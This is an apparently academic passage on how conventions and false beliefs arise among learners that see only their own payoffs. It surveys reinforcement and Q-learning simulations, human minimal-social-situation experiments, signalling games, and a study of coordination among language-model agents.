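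Roth-Erev reinforcement, named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, works like drawing balls from an urn. A player starts with one ball for each action, each a different colour. In every round, the player draws a ball at random, puts it back, takes the corresponding action, and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff it receives. Actions with high total payoffs become more likely, and each new payoff changes the probabilities less as the number of balls grows.

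Suppose a gambler chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out half the time. With reinforcement, the gambler eventually plays the better machine all the time, with probability one. Probe and adjust compares single payoffs, so a lucky payoff can make the worse machine look better, and in the long run the gambler plays the better machine only 70% of the time.

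The ranking can reverse with conventions. Skyrms applies both rules to Lewis's signalling game, in which a sender sees which of several equally likely situations has occurred and sends a signal, and a receiver sees the signal and acts. Both players earn 1 if the act suits the situation. With two situations, two signals and two acts, both rules lead to a perfect signalling system with probability one. With more of each, probe and adjust still always succeeds, at least if only one player probes at a time.

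Reinforcement learners can get stuck in partial pooling, where the sender uses the same signal for two situations and the receiver has to guess. Jeffrey Barrett simulated 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, and partial pooling was the outcome in 9.6% of runs with three situations, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. These learners can fail to reach a good convention even though the sender sees the situation and the receiver sees the signal, in addition to their payoffs.

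### Independent Q-learning

Computer scientists often use Q-learning, in which an agent stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After it receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new situation *s′*, it updates the value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The learning rate α determines how far each new experience moves the value, and γ is the weight on future rewards. An agent usually takes the action with the highest value but picks one at random with probability ε, its exploration rate. In a game with one situation and no weight on future rewards, the rule reduces to *Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α[*r* − *Q*(*a*)], a running average of the rewards from each action.

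In independent Q-learning, several agents each use Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment. A single Q-learning agent provably finds the best behaviour if the environment follows fixed probabilities, the agent keeps trying every action, and its exploration declines slowly enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that other agents count as a fixed environment only if they have stopped changing, so the guarantee does not apply while they are still learning. Independent Q-learners do reach equilibrium in some two-player games, but Zschache (2017) knew of no convergence results for games with more than two players.

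Zschache therefore simulated actors that followed melioration learning, a psychological theory that amounts to Q-learning with only one situation, where each value is the plain average of past payoffs. The actors explored at a rate of 0.1 throughout. Each actor in a pair chose A or B. They earned 10 each if both chose A and *b* each if both chose B, with *b* between 2 and 10. In game I, the two conventions are equally good when *b* = 10, and A is both better and safer when *b* is lower. In game II, B can be the safer choice even when it pays less.

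"Safer" here means risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Zschache contradicts himself about game II, describing A as risk-dominant "only if b > 4" and then B as risk-dominant above 4. The results fit the second statement, since groups settled on A when *b* was 2 and on B when it was above 4. A threshold of 4 implies that when two players choose different actions, the one who chose B earns 6 more than the one who chose A.

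Zschache first simulated 50,000 pairs for each game. After 1,000 rounds most pairs had coordinated, and some had settled on B even when A was better and safer. Melioration learners took about 100 rounds to settle, while Roth-Erev learners sometimes needed more than 10,000.

Larger groups were more predictable. Zschache arranged 50 actors in a ring, so that each played with two neighbours, and ran 1,000 such groups for each game. Each actor used the same set of values with both neighbours. When a game had a risk-dominant convention, every group eventually adopted it, even if everyone would have earned more from the other convention.

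An actor at the border between a stretch of As and a stretch of Bs has one neighbour of each kind. The risk-dominant action is, by definition, the one that earns more against such a pair, so it spreads along the ring. When neither action was risk-dominant, as in game I with *b* = 10, the borders stayed put and the ring remained divided. A border actor in that game earned 10 from one neighbour and nothing from the other, whichever action it chose.

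More connections helped these divided groups reach a single convention. With 20 partners each, about half of the groups in game I with *b* = 10 did so within 1,000 rounds, and with 40 or more, all of them did. Half of those settled on A and half on B. In game II with *b* = 4, well-connected groups settled on B, although A would have given them a payoff of 10 instead of 4.

Young's earlier theoretical work had also predicted risk-dominant conventions, but for players who knew their payoffs and had information about past play. Zschache's simulations showed that learners with neither could reach the same conventions. Garrido-Merchán also lists the selection of risk-dominant equilibria as a known effect of noisy independent learning. People seem to do better when they know the game. In experiments Zschache cites, participants who knew the payoffs and had information about one another's choices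 tended to reach the efficient convention even when it was riskier.

### Conventions among neural networks

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained 24 agents in a simulated field of berries in five colours. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience. An agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries of a given colour ripened faster the more of them there were, so every agent gained if the group planted a single colour, but agents with different favourites would earn the most from different colours.

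In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and three smaller groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred other colours. At first each group planted its own favourite. Later the agents that preferred blue began to plant red, followed by those that preferred yellow. Red became the shared convention even though more than half of the agents preferred another colour.

The conventions were incomplete because planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Once about 58% of the berries were the same colour, agents did better by leaving the planting to others. But when a group started with only yellow berries, agents with different tastes left the field as it was and all ate as much as possible. Even a group whose members all preferred red made little effort to replace the yellow berries.

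Besides their own payoffs, these agents could see the part of the field around them, including the berries' colours, and an agent that planted a berry took on its colour. But nobody told them the rules or one another's tastes, and their learning was model-free. A model-free learner adjusts stored values or habits after each experience, whereas a model-based learner predicts the consequences of its actions and plans ahead. Köster and colleagues argue that many human conventions may rest on habit in a similar way. If the wind changes, for example, Hume's two rowers have to find a new rhythm by trial and error rather than by reasoning.

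### Does a reward learner believe anything?

Suppose three independent Q-learners have settled on L in the majority game, and each explores at a rate of 0.1. Half of their random choices are L, so each picks R in 5% of rounds. For any one learner, the other two both pick R with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so the average payoff from L is 0.9975. They both pick L with probability 0.95², so the average payoff from R is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. After enough rounds, each learner's stored values will be close to these averages.

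Both values are accurate, but neither represents another player. Earlier, Ann wrongly thought that Cara picked R half the time. A Q-learner in Ann's place stores nothing about Cara that could be right or wrong. Zschache calls an action's value "a belief about the environment" and melioration a rudimentary form of belief learning, but adds that the actor builds no mental model of its situation.

A learner's value of 0.9975 for L doesn't show that it believes L yields a high payoff regardless of what the other players do. The payoff could be high because of the other players or for some unrelated reason, and the learner would act the same way in either case. The proof that Q-learning works for a single agent assumes a stable environment, but the learner need not believe that its environment is stable.

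Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, describes agents that model their partners, unlike learners that see only their own payoffs. Each agent counts how often each partner has taken each action and chooses the best reply to those frequencies. In one example, two agents earn 1 if they both end up on the left or both on the right, but a move goes the wrong way 10% of the time. Each sees where the other ended up but not where it tried to go. If an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to try either side and then sees it on the left, it should conclude that there is a 0.9 probability that the partner tried to go left. It can then add 0.9 to its count for left and 0.1 to its count for right.

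The same method works when a player sees only her own payoffs, if she knows the rules, but it can leave a belief uncorrected. Suppose Ann starts out thinking that Ben and Cara each pick L half the time, independently. She picks L and earns 1, which rules out only the case in which both picked R. She then raises her probability that Cara picked L from ½ to ⅔, and does the same for Ben. But if she had been certain from the start that Ben picks L, she would have learned nothing about Cara from earning 1, and her estimate for Cara would stay at ½ no matter how often Cara picked L.

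Only a learner like this seems able to hold false beliefs about other players. To be wrong about Cara, a learner needs a state that represents her behaviour, correctly or incorrectly. We could pretend that a Q-learner has such a state, but many different conjectures about Cara would explain its choices equally well, so we would have no reason to ascribe one rather than another.

But a reward learner can be wrong about its own payoffs. Suppose Cara is a Q-learner who tried Stag ten times when nobody else was hunting, and so values it at 0. Ann and Ben then begin to hunt, and Stag would now give her 3. If she has stopped exploring, her value for Stag will stay at 0 and she will keep taking Hare, just like the earlier Cara who believed that nobody hunted. If she still explores at a rate of 0.1, she will try Stag about once every 20 rounds. After six successes, Stag's average payoff will be above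 1, so she will join the hunt after roughly 120 rounds.

Her stored value can reasonably be called false, because it is an incorrect estimate of a payoff. Whether to call it a belief is partly a matter of terminology. The important difference is that the Q-learner is wrong about the payoff from Stag, while the belief-based player is wrong about what Ann and Ben do, even though both make the same mistake in practice. The difference is clearer in the majority game, where a belief-based player can be wrong about a partner while all of a Q-learner's values are correct.

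A learner that models its partners can also change sides at once after an announcement, as Sweden's drivers did, while a reward learner needs time. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds on L, two of the three players switch to R. If the third averages all its past payoffs and explores at a rate of 0.1, it will need about another 1,000 rounds to switch, because its average for R must first catch up with its average for L. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 gives recent payoffs more weight and would switch after about 20 rounds. Köster and colleagues use the same contrast between immediate and delayed switching to distinguish plans from habits.

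A learner that stores only two averages cannot also track what other agents are about to do. An agent with a neural network might develop internal states that do this, if it can see the others and tracking them helps it earn rewards. "Model-free" describes only how the agent learns, so one would have to examine the network to find out what it represents.

### Can rational players do better?

Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that individual rationality does not guarantee coordination. Their two players repeatedly play a game like the dinner game. Unlike these simple learners, they see every action and have common knowledge of the rules and of each other's rationality.

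Suppose the two players meet at Luigi's for the first time. One may conclude that they will keep going to Luigi's, and the other that they will alternate between Luigi's and Fabio's. Both theories fit what has happened, and either would work if both players followed it, but players with different theories may miss each other the next evening. More meetings do not solve this, because any finite history fits countless patterns that differ later. Goyal and Janssen call this the projection problem, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction.

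Goyal and Janssen also consider a player who thinks her partner will probably go to Luigi's next time, however often she has seen him at Fabio's. She keeps going to Luigi's, he keeps going to Fabio's, and they never meet. Her forecasts fail every evening, but no finite number of failures rules out the theory that he will switch tomorrow. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem excludes such cases by requiring a grain of truth in players' initial beliefs. Goyal and Janssen reply that there are far too many possible strategies for a player to give each one some probability. Players who happen to give weight to the right ones must already share a kind of convention about which patterns are normal.

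They make a similar criticism of Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, who had proposed that players choose a jointly optimal plan. With two restaurants, several plans are jointly optimal, including always repeating a successful meeting and always alternating after one, so players still have to coordinate on a plan. Coordinating can be easier with three restaurants than with two. If the players have no shared way of labelling the restaurants and go to different ones on the first evening, both can go to the third on the next, and this plan is uniquely best. But each player has to find out where the other went, and with payoff-only feedback they would learn only that they had missed each other.

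Simple learners avoid the projection problem because their rules do not let them consider alternating. A player that repeats whatever worked last time always projects the past in the same way, and if its partner does the same, they stay coordinated. Goyal and Janssen would probably reply that this leaves unexplained why the players share a rule. Young's theorem, for example, requires everyone to use his. A programmer can give every agent the same rule, and people may share habits of learning because they share a biology. In both cases the players have something in common before the first round, but it need not be a belief about one another.

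## Experiments with people who did not know they were coordinating

Simple learning rules can bring simulated players to a convention even if each sees only its own payoffs. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have put people in much the same position to see whether they learn to coordinate and, sometimes, what they believe about their situation. Many of these experiments use the minimal social situation, in which people determine one another's payoffs without knowing the rules. In the strict form, they don't know that anyone else is involved, while in the informed form they know that others affect their payoffs but not how.

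Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, give an everyday example. Every morning, Alf packs either raisins or cheese sticks for his son, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. The parents don't know that the children share their snacks at school. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter is allergic to cheese. Each parent's choice therefore decides whether the other parent's child falls ill, but doesn't affect their own child.

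In the laboratory, each player has two buttons, C and D. In a pair, pressing C rewards the other player, and pressing D gives them nothing or a punishment. Psychologists call this game mutual fate control. In larger groups, the players form a ring, and each player's choice determines the next player's payoff.

In an ordinary coordination game, a player's own choice affects her payoff. Someone alone at Luigi's, for example, would have done better at Fabio's. In mutual fate control, a player who gets nothing would also have got nothing by pressing the other button. Every combination of choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including everybody pressing D, but none is strict.

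Joint cooperation is the only combination that rewards everyone. Because it has no equally good alternative, it is not a convention under the provisional definition. The experiments test the narrower question of whether people can settle on behaviour that suits them all while they are wrong about where their payoffs come from.

### Win-stay, lose-shift around a ring

In 1959, the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley suggested that people in this situation use win-stay, lose-shift. To see where this rule leads, write C as 0 and D as 1, and let *x*ᵢ be player *i*'s latest choice. Player *i*'s payoff depends on its predecessor in the ring, player *i* − 1. If the predecessor chose 0, player *i* gets a reward and stays. If the predecessor chose 1, player *i* switches, which is the same as adding 1 if we count 1 + 1 as 0. Both cases fit one formula:

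new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₁ (modulo 2).

With two players, both new choices equal *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the players make the same choice after one step. At the next step, each adds two equal numbers and gets 0. If they start with D and C, for example, they move to D and D, then to C and C. Whatever they choose first, both choose C by the third round and keep choosing it.

Three players who start at 1, 0, 0 move to 1, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 1, then 0, 1, 1, and then back to 1, 1, 0. They repeat this cycle forever, with two of them always on D.

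This follows from the formula, because a group moves to all-C only if each player's choice equals its predecessor's, so that all the choices are the same. Each choice helps determine exactly two choices in the next round, so the number of Ds is always even after the first round. In a group with an odd number of players, all-D has an odd number of Ds and so can occur only in the first round. Such a group therefore reaches joint cooperation only if everyone starts with the same choice. If first choices are random, the chance of this is 1 in 4 for three players and 1 in 16 for five.

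Four players who start at 1, 0, 0, 0 move to 1, 1, 0, 0, then 1, 0, 1, 0, then 1, 1, 1, 1, and then 0, 0, 0, 0. They reach 0, 0, 0, 0 within four steps from any start. Two steps of the rule turn *x*ᵢ into *x*ᵢ + 2*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ₋₂, which equals *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₂ modulo 2 because the middle term is even. Four steps turn it into *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₄. In a ring of four, the player four places back is player *i*, so the result is 2*x*ᵢ, which is 0 modulo 2.

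The same doubling works for any number of players that is a power of two, such as 8 or 16. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved this in 1990. Groups of other even sizes succeed from only some starting combinations. For six players, 4 of the 64 possible combinations work.

A little randomness removes the dependence on group size. Under a rule Colman named Optimistic Pavlov, a player chooses C whenever win-stay, lose-shift requires C. When it requires D, the player chooses D only with some probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1. Once everyone chooses C, they all keep choosing it. From any other position, each player has at least a 1 − *p* chance of choosing C next, so eventually all of them choose it in the same round. With three players and *p* = ½, the chance that all three choose C is at least 1 in 8 every round.

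This rule favours C, but a player who doesn't know the game can't tell which button is C. Colman and colleagues also describe the rule as adding errors only after unrewarded rounds, and a player could follow that version without knowing which button is C. It also works at every group size. Once everyone plays C, they still keep playing it. From any other position, D can spread from player to player until everyone plays it, and then they may all switch to C together.

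### From electric shocks to points

Sidowski, who discovered the effect as a doctoral student, seated pairs of people in separate rooms and attached electrodes to their hands. Each person had two buttons, one that gave the other person a point and one that gave them a painful shock. Neither knew about the other. As Colman and colleagues recount, later researchers replaced the shocks with negative points. People in such experiments typically chose C about 75% of the time after 200 rounds, and a few pairs ended up choosing it in every round. The early experimenters interviewed participants afterwards and found that none had guessed they were linked to another person.

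Mitropoulos (2000), in *Learning under minimal information*, doubts that these people were unaware. In Sidowski's experiments, they pressed whenever they liked, several hundred times in up to five minutes, and each press affected the other person at once. Mitropoulos argues that they must soon have noticed that a person was responding. Later experimenters made both players choose at set times, but this was also a clue, because someone working alone would have no reason to wait.

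Kelley and co-authors (1962) compared simultaneous choices with alternating ones, and found that people learned to cooperate only when they chose simultaneously. Win-stay, lose-shift predicts this. Suppose Ann is on D, Ben is on C, and they take turns to respond to each other's latest choice. Ben gets a bad result and switches to D, which gives Ann a bad result, so she switches to C. This rewards Ben, so he stays on D. Ann gets another bad result and switches back to D. Ben then switches to C, which rewards Ann, so she stays on D. They are back where they started, so they will never both settle on C. People's individual choices fitted the rule less well, since they tended to stay after a reward but did not reliably switch after a punishment.

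Both teams also tested whether knowing about the other person helped. Sidowski (1957) told some participants that someone in another room controlled their shocks and points, and that they controlled that person's. These participants cooperated no more than the others. Kelley and co-authors found that similar information helped slightly.

Kelley and co-authors also ran 28 groups of three and 14 groups of four in the strict form. After 150 rounds, groups of both sizes were still choosing C about half the time, as they would have by chance. Smith and Murdoch (1970) found a small increase in groups of four and none in groups of three. The theorem predicts this difference, but a group of four that followed the rule exactly would have been cooperating fully by the fifth round.

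### Four experiments with money and computers

Colman and colleagues ran the strict form again on networked computers with real money. In their first experiment, 85 students formed ten pairs and five groups each of three, four and six. Each student chose between the J and K keys 200 times and received 5 pence or nothing after each choice. The computers added random delays so that nobody could guess from the timing that others were involved. The instructions said that the payoffs were not random and that participants should try to work out what determined them.

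Colman and colleagues gave people more help in three further experiments, with five groups of each size. The table shows the percentage of C choices in the first and last blocks of each experiment. A block is 50 rounds in experiments 1 and 2, and 10 rounds in experiments 3 and 4.

| Experiment | Rounds | Pairs | Threes | Fours | Sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Players know nothing of one another | 200 | 57 → 67 | 50 → 51 | 50 → 50 | 55 → 56 |
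| 2. Players know that they are linked | 200 | 58 → 60 | 47 → 43 | 54 → 48 | not run |
| 3. Players talk every 10 rounds and learn of the link after 30 | 50 | 48 → 80 | 59 → 76 | 49 → 53 | not run |
| 4. Players know of the link and can win £1 or lose 50p each round | 50 | not run | 49 → 55 | 62 → 54 | not run |

In the first experiment, only the pairs learned. The change across their four blocks narrowly missed statistical significance, but a trend line through all 200 rounds rose clearly. Partners' choices also became more alike. The correlation between them rose from 0.12 in the first block to 0.42 in the last, while the correlation between people in different pairs stayed near zero.

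After the last round, a short questionnaire asked participants what they thought determined their payoffs. All 85 wrongly believed that they had been making decisions on their own, and none had guessed that other people were involved. But only the 20 people in pairs showed any sign of learning to coordinate, and even they were choosing D a third of the time at the end.

A participant in a successful pair could also easily form a false belief about her own buttons. Suppose Ann's J and Ben's J are both C, and the pair has settled on J. Ann is likely to think that J pays 5 pence and K might not. If she tries K once, she still gets paid, but Ben gets nothing and switches buttons for the next round. When she returns to J in that round, she gets nothing. This suggests to her that K pays and J doesn't, although neither button affects her own payoff in the round when she presses it. Trying the other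 action would correct the beliefs of the inactive users and the hare hunter, but it replaces one of Ann's errors with another.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, groups of four should also succeed. Colman and colleagues think they failed because people follow the rule too loosely. People in pairs switched after 29% of rewards in the first block and 16% in the last. After an unrewarded round, people in groups of every size repeated their choice about half the time, as they would if choosing at random, so in practice they followed only the win-stay half of the rule.

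Errors do far more damage in larger groups because returning to cooperation takes more correct responses. Suppose that players make errors after 20% of rewards and 50% of failures. A pair on D and C needs two correct steps to reach joint cooperation, in which the players respond correctly to three failures and one reward. The chance is 0.5³ × 0.8, or about 1 in 10. Four players on D, C, C, C need four correct steps, in which they respond correctly to nine failures and seven rewards. The chance is 0.5⁹ × 0.8⁷, or about 1 in 2,400.

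Colman and colleagues simulated players with these error rates, halving both rates every 200 rounds. Cooperation rose from 54% to 67% in pairs but stayed at about 50% in groups of four. This matches the first experiment well, though the researchers had chosen the error rates to fit its results. The simulation fitted Experiments 3 and 4 better if errors declined much faster.

The ring also makes mistakes hard to correct because a mistake does not lower the payoff of the person who makes it. If everyone is on C and Ann presses D by mistake, she still gets her reward, so she has a reason to press D again. In the majority game, by contrast, a player who leaves a unanimous group immediately sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0, so they have a reason to return.

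Colman and colleagues conclude that couples and business partners can learn to coordinate without explicit communication, but that larger groups "simply cannot". Their experiments don't support such a general claim, because they tested larger groups only in rings where, unlike in most coordination games, a player's choice had no effect on their own payoff.

### Why it did not help to know about the link

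In experiment 2, Colman and colleagues told participants that the computers were linked and that others in the group might affect their payments. These pairs did slightly worse than those in experiment 1, who were not told this. The comparison is rough, because experiment 2 had only five pairs and used sixth-form students instead of university students, but the result agrees with Sidowski's from 1957.

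Colman and colleagues suggest that the information gave people more false hypotheses to consider. Someone who thinks she is alone might suspect that J is better than K, or that the computer rewards alternation. Someone who knows about the others can also suspect that the group must match, that one member must differ, or that the majority wins. All of these ideas are wrong, and testing them means pressing buttons in patterns that confuse everyone else. The information also doesn't help her choose, because she still cannot see how her choice affects anyone.

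*An Experiment on the Value of Structural Information* (Mitropoulos, 2001) supports this explanation. Pairs played mutual fate control for 100 rounds and saw only their own payoffs. All the players knew that they were playing with another person and that nothing was random. Without further information, 7 of 17 pairs learned to cooperate. Mitropoulos told another 14 pairs that each person had one action that gave the other a point and one that gave nothing, but not which was which, and 13 of these pairs learned to cooperate. Knowing how their actions could affect each other made a large difference, while knowing only that they were linked to another person seems to have made little.

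Participants described their strategies afterwards. One in the better-informed group wrote that anyone who still didn't know which button to press after 20 rounds "cannot think logically". Of the 25 who answered in that group, 16 mentioned staying with an action after a reward. Of the 32 in the less-informed group, 7 mentioned this, half said they had chosen at random at some point, and 9 said they had alternated between the two actions.

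Mitropoulos (2001), in *Little information, efficiency and learning*, reports that participants in the earlier experiment on mutual fate control, who had less information, made various guesses about the payoff table and were rarely right. Some assumed that they were playing an ordinary coordination game and had to find a matching pair of actions. They were wrong about what determined their payoffs, but unlike the mistaken participants in Colman's first experiment, they knew that they had a partner.

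Talking can correct such errors, but not reliably. In Colman's experiment 3, group members could discuss the task for up to a minute after every ten rounds. The groups of three made no progress until they learned, after round 30, that they affected one another. Two of these five groups then cooperated perfectly in the last ten rounds, apparently because their members had worked out the answer together. The groups of four had the same help but didn't improve. In experiment 4, larger payments didn't help either.

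More detailed information seems to help in other games as well. In *A Description-Experience Gap in Social Interactions* (2013), Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some participants did not know they had a partner, some knew only that they had one, some also saw the partner's actions and payoffs, and some had the full payoff table as well. People cooperated more the more information they had, mainly because they were more likely to return a partner's cooperation, which they could do deliberately only if they could recognise it.

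### Ordinary coordination with little information

People find it easier to coordinate if their own choices affect their payoffs. In Mitropoulos's *Little information, efficiency and learning*, 120 students each played four games of 40 rounds, with a new partner for each game. They had a list of the possible games but did not know which one they were playing, and they saw only their own payoffs. By Mitropoulos's criterion, 53 of 60 pairs learned to coordinate in a coordination game with the same structure as the dinner game, but only 30 of 60 did in mutual fate control. Pairs that succeeded in the coordination game had usually started coordinating by about the seventh round.

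These 53 pairs are the clearest example of people reaching a convention when they saw only their own payoffs. Either of two matching arrangements would have worked equally well, and nobody showed them what their partners did. But they knew they had partners and might need to coordinate.

Win-stay, lose-shift cannot explain their success, because two people who fail to coordinate would both switch and keep failing. The rule works better if players toss a coin after a failure to decide whether to switch, which gives the pair an even chance of coordinating in the next round. Participants did roughly this, changing their action after about half of their failures, but they also changed it after many of their successes. Much of their behaviour followed patterns that lasted several rounds, which Mitropoulos thinks they used to explore the game.

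In the three-player majority game, strict win-stay, lose-shift would bring all three players into agreement by the second round. If they split at first, only the odd one out earns 0, so she switches while the other two stay. None of these experimenters tested that game. Their evidence about groups of three comes from rings, where the same rule fails three times out of four if first choices are random.

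Mitropoulos didn't tell participants which game they had played, even afterwards, and analysed their choices instead of their beliefs. Payoffs alone would often have left them unsure which game it was. Someone who keeps choosing A and always earns 1 could be in any of the possible games, as long as her partner also keeps to one action. She could follow the convention perfectly while wrongly believing that her partner's choice alone decides her payoff, as in mutual fate control.

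In *Learning strategic environments*, Nicklisch (2011) also had people play simple two-player coordination games without knowing the rules. Some saw only their own payoffs, and others also saw what their opponent chose. Those who saw only payoffs learned in a short-sighted way, whereas those who also saw the opponent's choices looked further ahead and reacted more strongly to differences in payoff. So two groups with the same convention may have learned it in different ways.

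Coordination is harder if only one combination of actions works. Franco, Blume and Duffy, in *Organizational Learning*, studied pairs in which each person chooses between two actions without seeing the partner's actions or receiving any messages. Only one of the four combinations succeeds. Blume and Franco (2002), in *Learning from Failure*, had analysed such games assuming that the players must use the same strategy.

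A pair's first attempt has a 1 in 4 chance of success. If it fails, each person's best second move is to switch, which gives them a 1 in 3 chance. If that fails too, exactly one of them must switch, but they have no way to agree on which. Their best option in the third round is for each to toss a coin, which succeeds 1 time in 4. A manager who could direct both people would need at most four attempts.

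*Decentralized Organizational Learning* (Blume, Duffy and Franco, 2009) tested how people cope with this problem by comparing their choices with those of a rational model. Such a comparison can show whether people switch as often as they should, but not what they think their partner is doing. A person might choose at random because she knows she can't predict her partner, or because she has given up looking for a pattern.

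### When experimenters ask what people believe

In *Can You Guess the Game You're Playing?*, Oechssler and Schipper (2000) examined whether people in two-player games learn the important features of the payoffs, such as the best reply to each action, and whether they reach an equilibrium regardless of how well they understand the game. The games included a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and participants earned money for correct answers about their opponents' payoffs.

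Play moved towards Nash equilibrium even though participants could not fully work out what game they were playing. They had more reason than usual to explore, since they were paid for correct answers and could earn more in later rounds, so people without such incentives would probably understand the game less well. However, the participants' errors were about their opponents' payoffs, and therefore about why their opponents acted as they did. Someone can be wrong about these things and still accurately predict what an opponent will do.

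### Conventions of meaning

Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, tested people in Lewis's signalling game. Each session had six senders and six receivers. The computer paired them at random in every round, and sessions usually lasted 60 rounds. The signals were abstract symbols chosen so that none would seem naturally suited to a situation.

After each round, both partners saw the situation, the signal, the act and whether they had succeeded. They therefore knew far more than people who see only their own payoffs, but they could not see what happened in the other five pairs.

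With two situations, most sessions reached a convention: seven of eight with two signals, six of eight with three, and five of eight with six. Coordination was much harder with three situations and only two signals. Two signals cannot distinguish all three situations, so the best possible success rate is two thirds, and only 3 of 12 sessions came close to it. These results also count against Colman's general claim about larger groups, since populations of twelve established conventions without communicating outside the game.

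People learned much faster than Roth-Erev reinforcement learners would. With two situations and two signals, about 90% of people took the next opportunity to repeat the choice that had brought their first success, whereas reinforcement learners would do so two thirds of the time. Cochran and Barrett think people instead use win-stay, lose-shift with inertia, changing a choice only after it has failed several times in a row. Simulated players who switched after two failures matched people's success rates more than eight times as closely as reinforcement learners did.

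Inertia protects a convention from mistakes. Under ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, one slip makes both partners change, which may cause further failures. A player who waits for a second failure before changing ignores an isolated slip, much as a watchful player does in Young's trial and error learning.

Cochran and Barrett surveyed participants after the last round. In the version with too few signals, some said they had guessed throughout, and one remarked, "Group A did not affect my symbols". As a claim about the game this was false, because Group A was the senders. But in a session where no convention formed, the signals would have carried little information, and a receiver would have lost little by ignoring them.

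Participants in the successful sessions could have held a false belief that would have been harder to notice. When there were more signals than situations, different senders often used different signals for the same situation. This happened in five of the six successful sessions with three signals and in all five with six signals. Most senders used only one signal for each situation, but receivers had to learn all the signals that senders used.

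A sender never saw the other senders' signals, so she could believe that everyone used the same signal as she did, and every success would fit that belief. She would be wrong about what others in her group did, even though the convention worked and she followed it correctly. Her choices would be the same either way, so an experimenter would have to ask her what she believed.

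## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. It seems easier to find out what a player believes when the player is a language model, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An experimenter can also control exactly what such an agent knows about a game, because the agent gets the rules and the history of play from its prompt.

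To judge what we can learn about false beliefs from such a study, we need to know whether the agents' feedback left out what the others did, whether a shared convention formed, and whether anyone compared the agents' beliefs with the truth.

### Reaching a total without seeing the other guesses

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) comes closest to payoff-only feedback, with a guessing game adapted from research on human groups. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, which is slightly more than they would learn from a payoff alone. Each agent's prompt lists its own past guesses and these results.

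Agents that all reason in the same way get stuck when coordinating requires them to do different things, as it does for the two people whose phone call drops. Suppose ten agents face a target of 87, and each keeps guessing the midpoint of the range that seems to remain, rounding up. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9 and 8, for totals of 250, 120, 60, 90 and 80. Each has now seen that 8 was too low and 9 too high. They would hit the target if three of them picked 8 and the other seven picked 9, but they have no way to agree on who picks which number.

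In trials with 3 to 15 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra group member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. The odds rose with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, presumably because randomness helped identical agents to differ.

Riedl then ran 600 groups of ten under three prompts. The first contained only a description of the game and some advice on strategy. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. All three prompts included an instruction to start by guessing the midpoint, which encouraged the identical behaviour that fails.

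GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the prompts changed how well agents' guesses predicted the group's error in the next round. Riedl measured this with mutual information, *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃; *V*), which is the amount that knowing three agents' current guesses, *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃, reduces one's uncertainty about that error, *V*. After corrections for chance and for trends over time, the mutual information was about zero under the first two prompts and clearly positive under the third, which asked agents to think about one another. Three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the most informative pair among them did.

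Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, which succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Game and advice only | With personas | With personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped all four models, but three of them did worse when they also had to think about the other agents. Differences in behavior among agents were not enough for a group to succeed. With the first prompt, members of the same group differed significantly in 86% of the small Llama model's groups and 64% of Gemini's, but Gemini's groups succeeded more than five times as often.

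The game ends when a group first reaches its target, so the group never has to solve the same problem twice and has no occasion to form a lasting convention. The agents' written reasoning does contain relevant errors, however. Some Qwen3 agents saw that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and reread the instructions in search of a whole number in between. If the others had kept their guesses, moving from 8 to 9 would have raised the total by exactly 1, which can't take it from below a whole-number target to above it, so the others must have changed their guesses too. Some agents suspected this. Another decided to assume that the others' guesses hadn't changed, because it couldn't otherwise apply the strategy it had been given.

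One agent that had to think about the others expected them to "flank me with 8 and 10" and so bracket the mystery number. It seems to have treated each guess as a separate attempt at the number instead of as part of a sum. An agent could hold this false belief about the game and still contribute a useful number. Riedl quotes such passages as illustrations and did not score them against the other agents' guesses.

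### Choosing before there is any feedback

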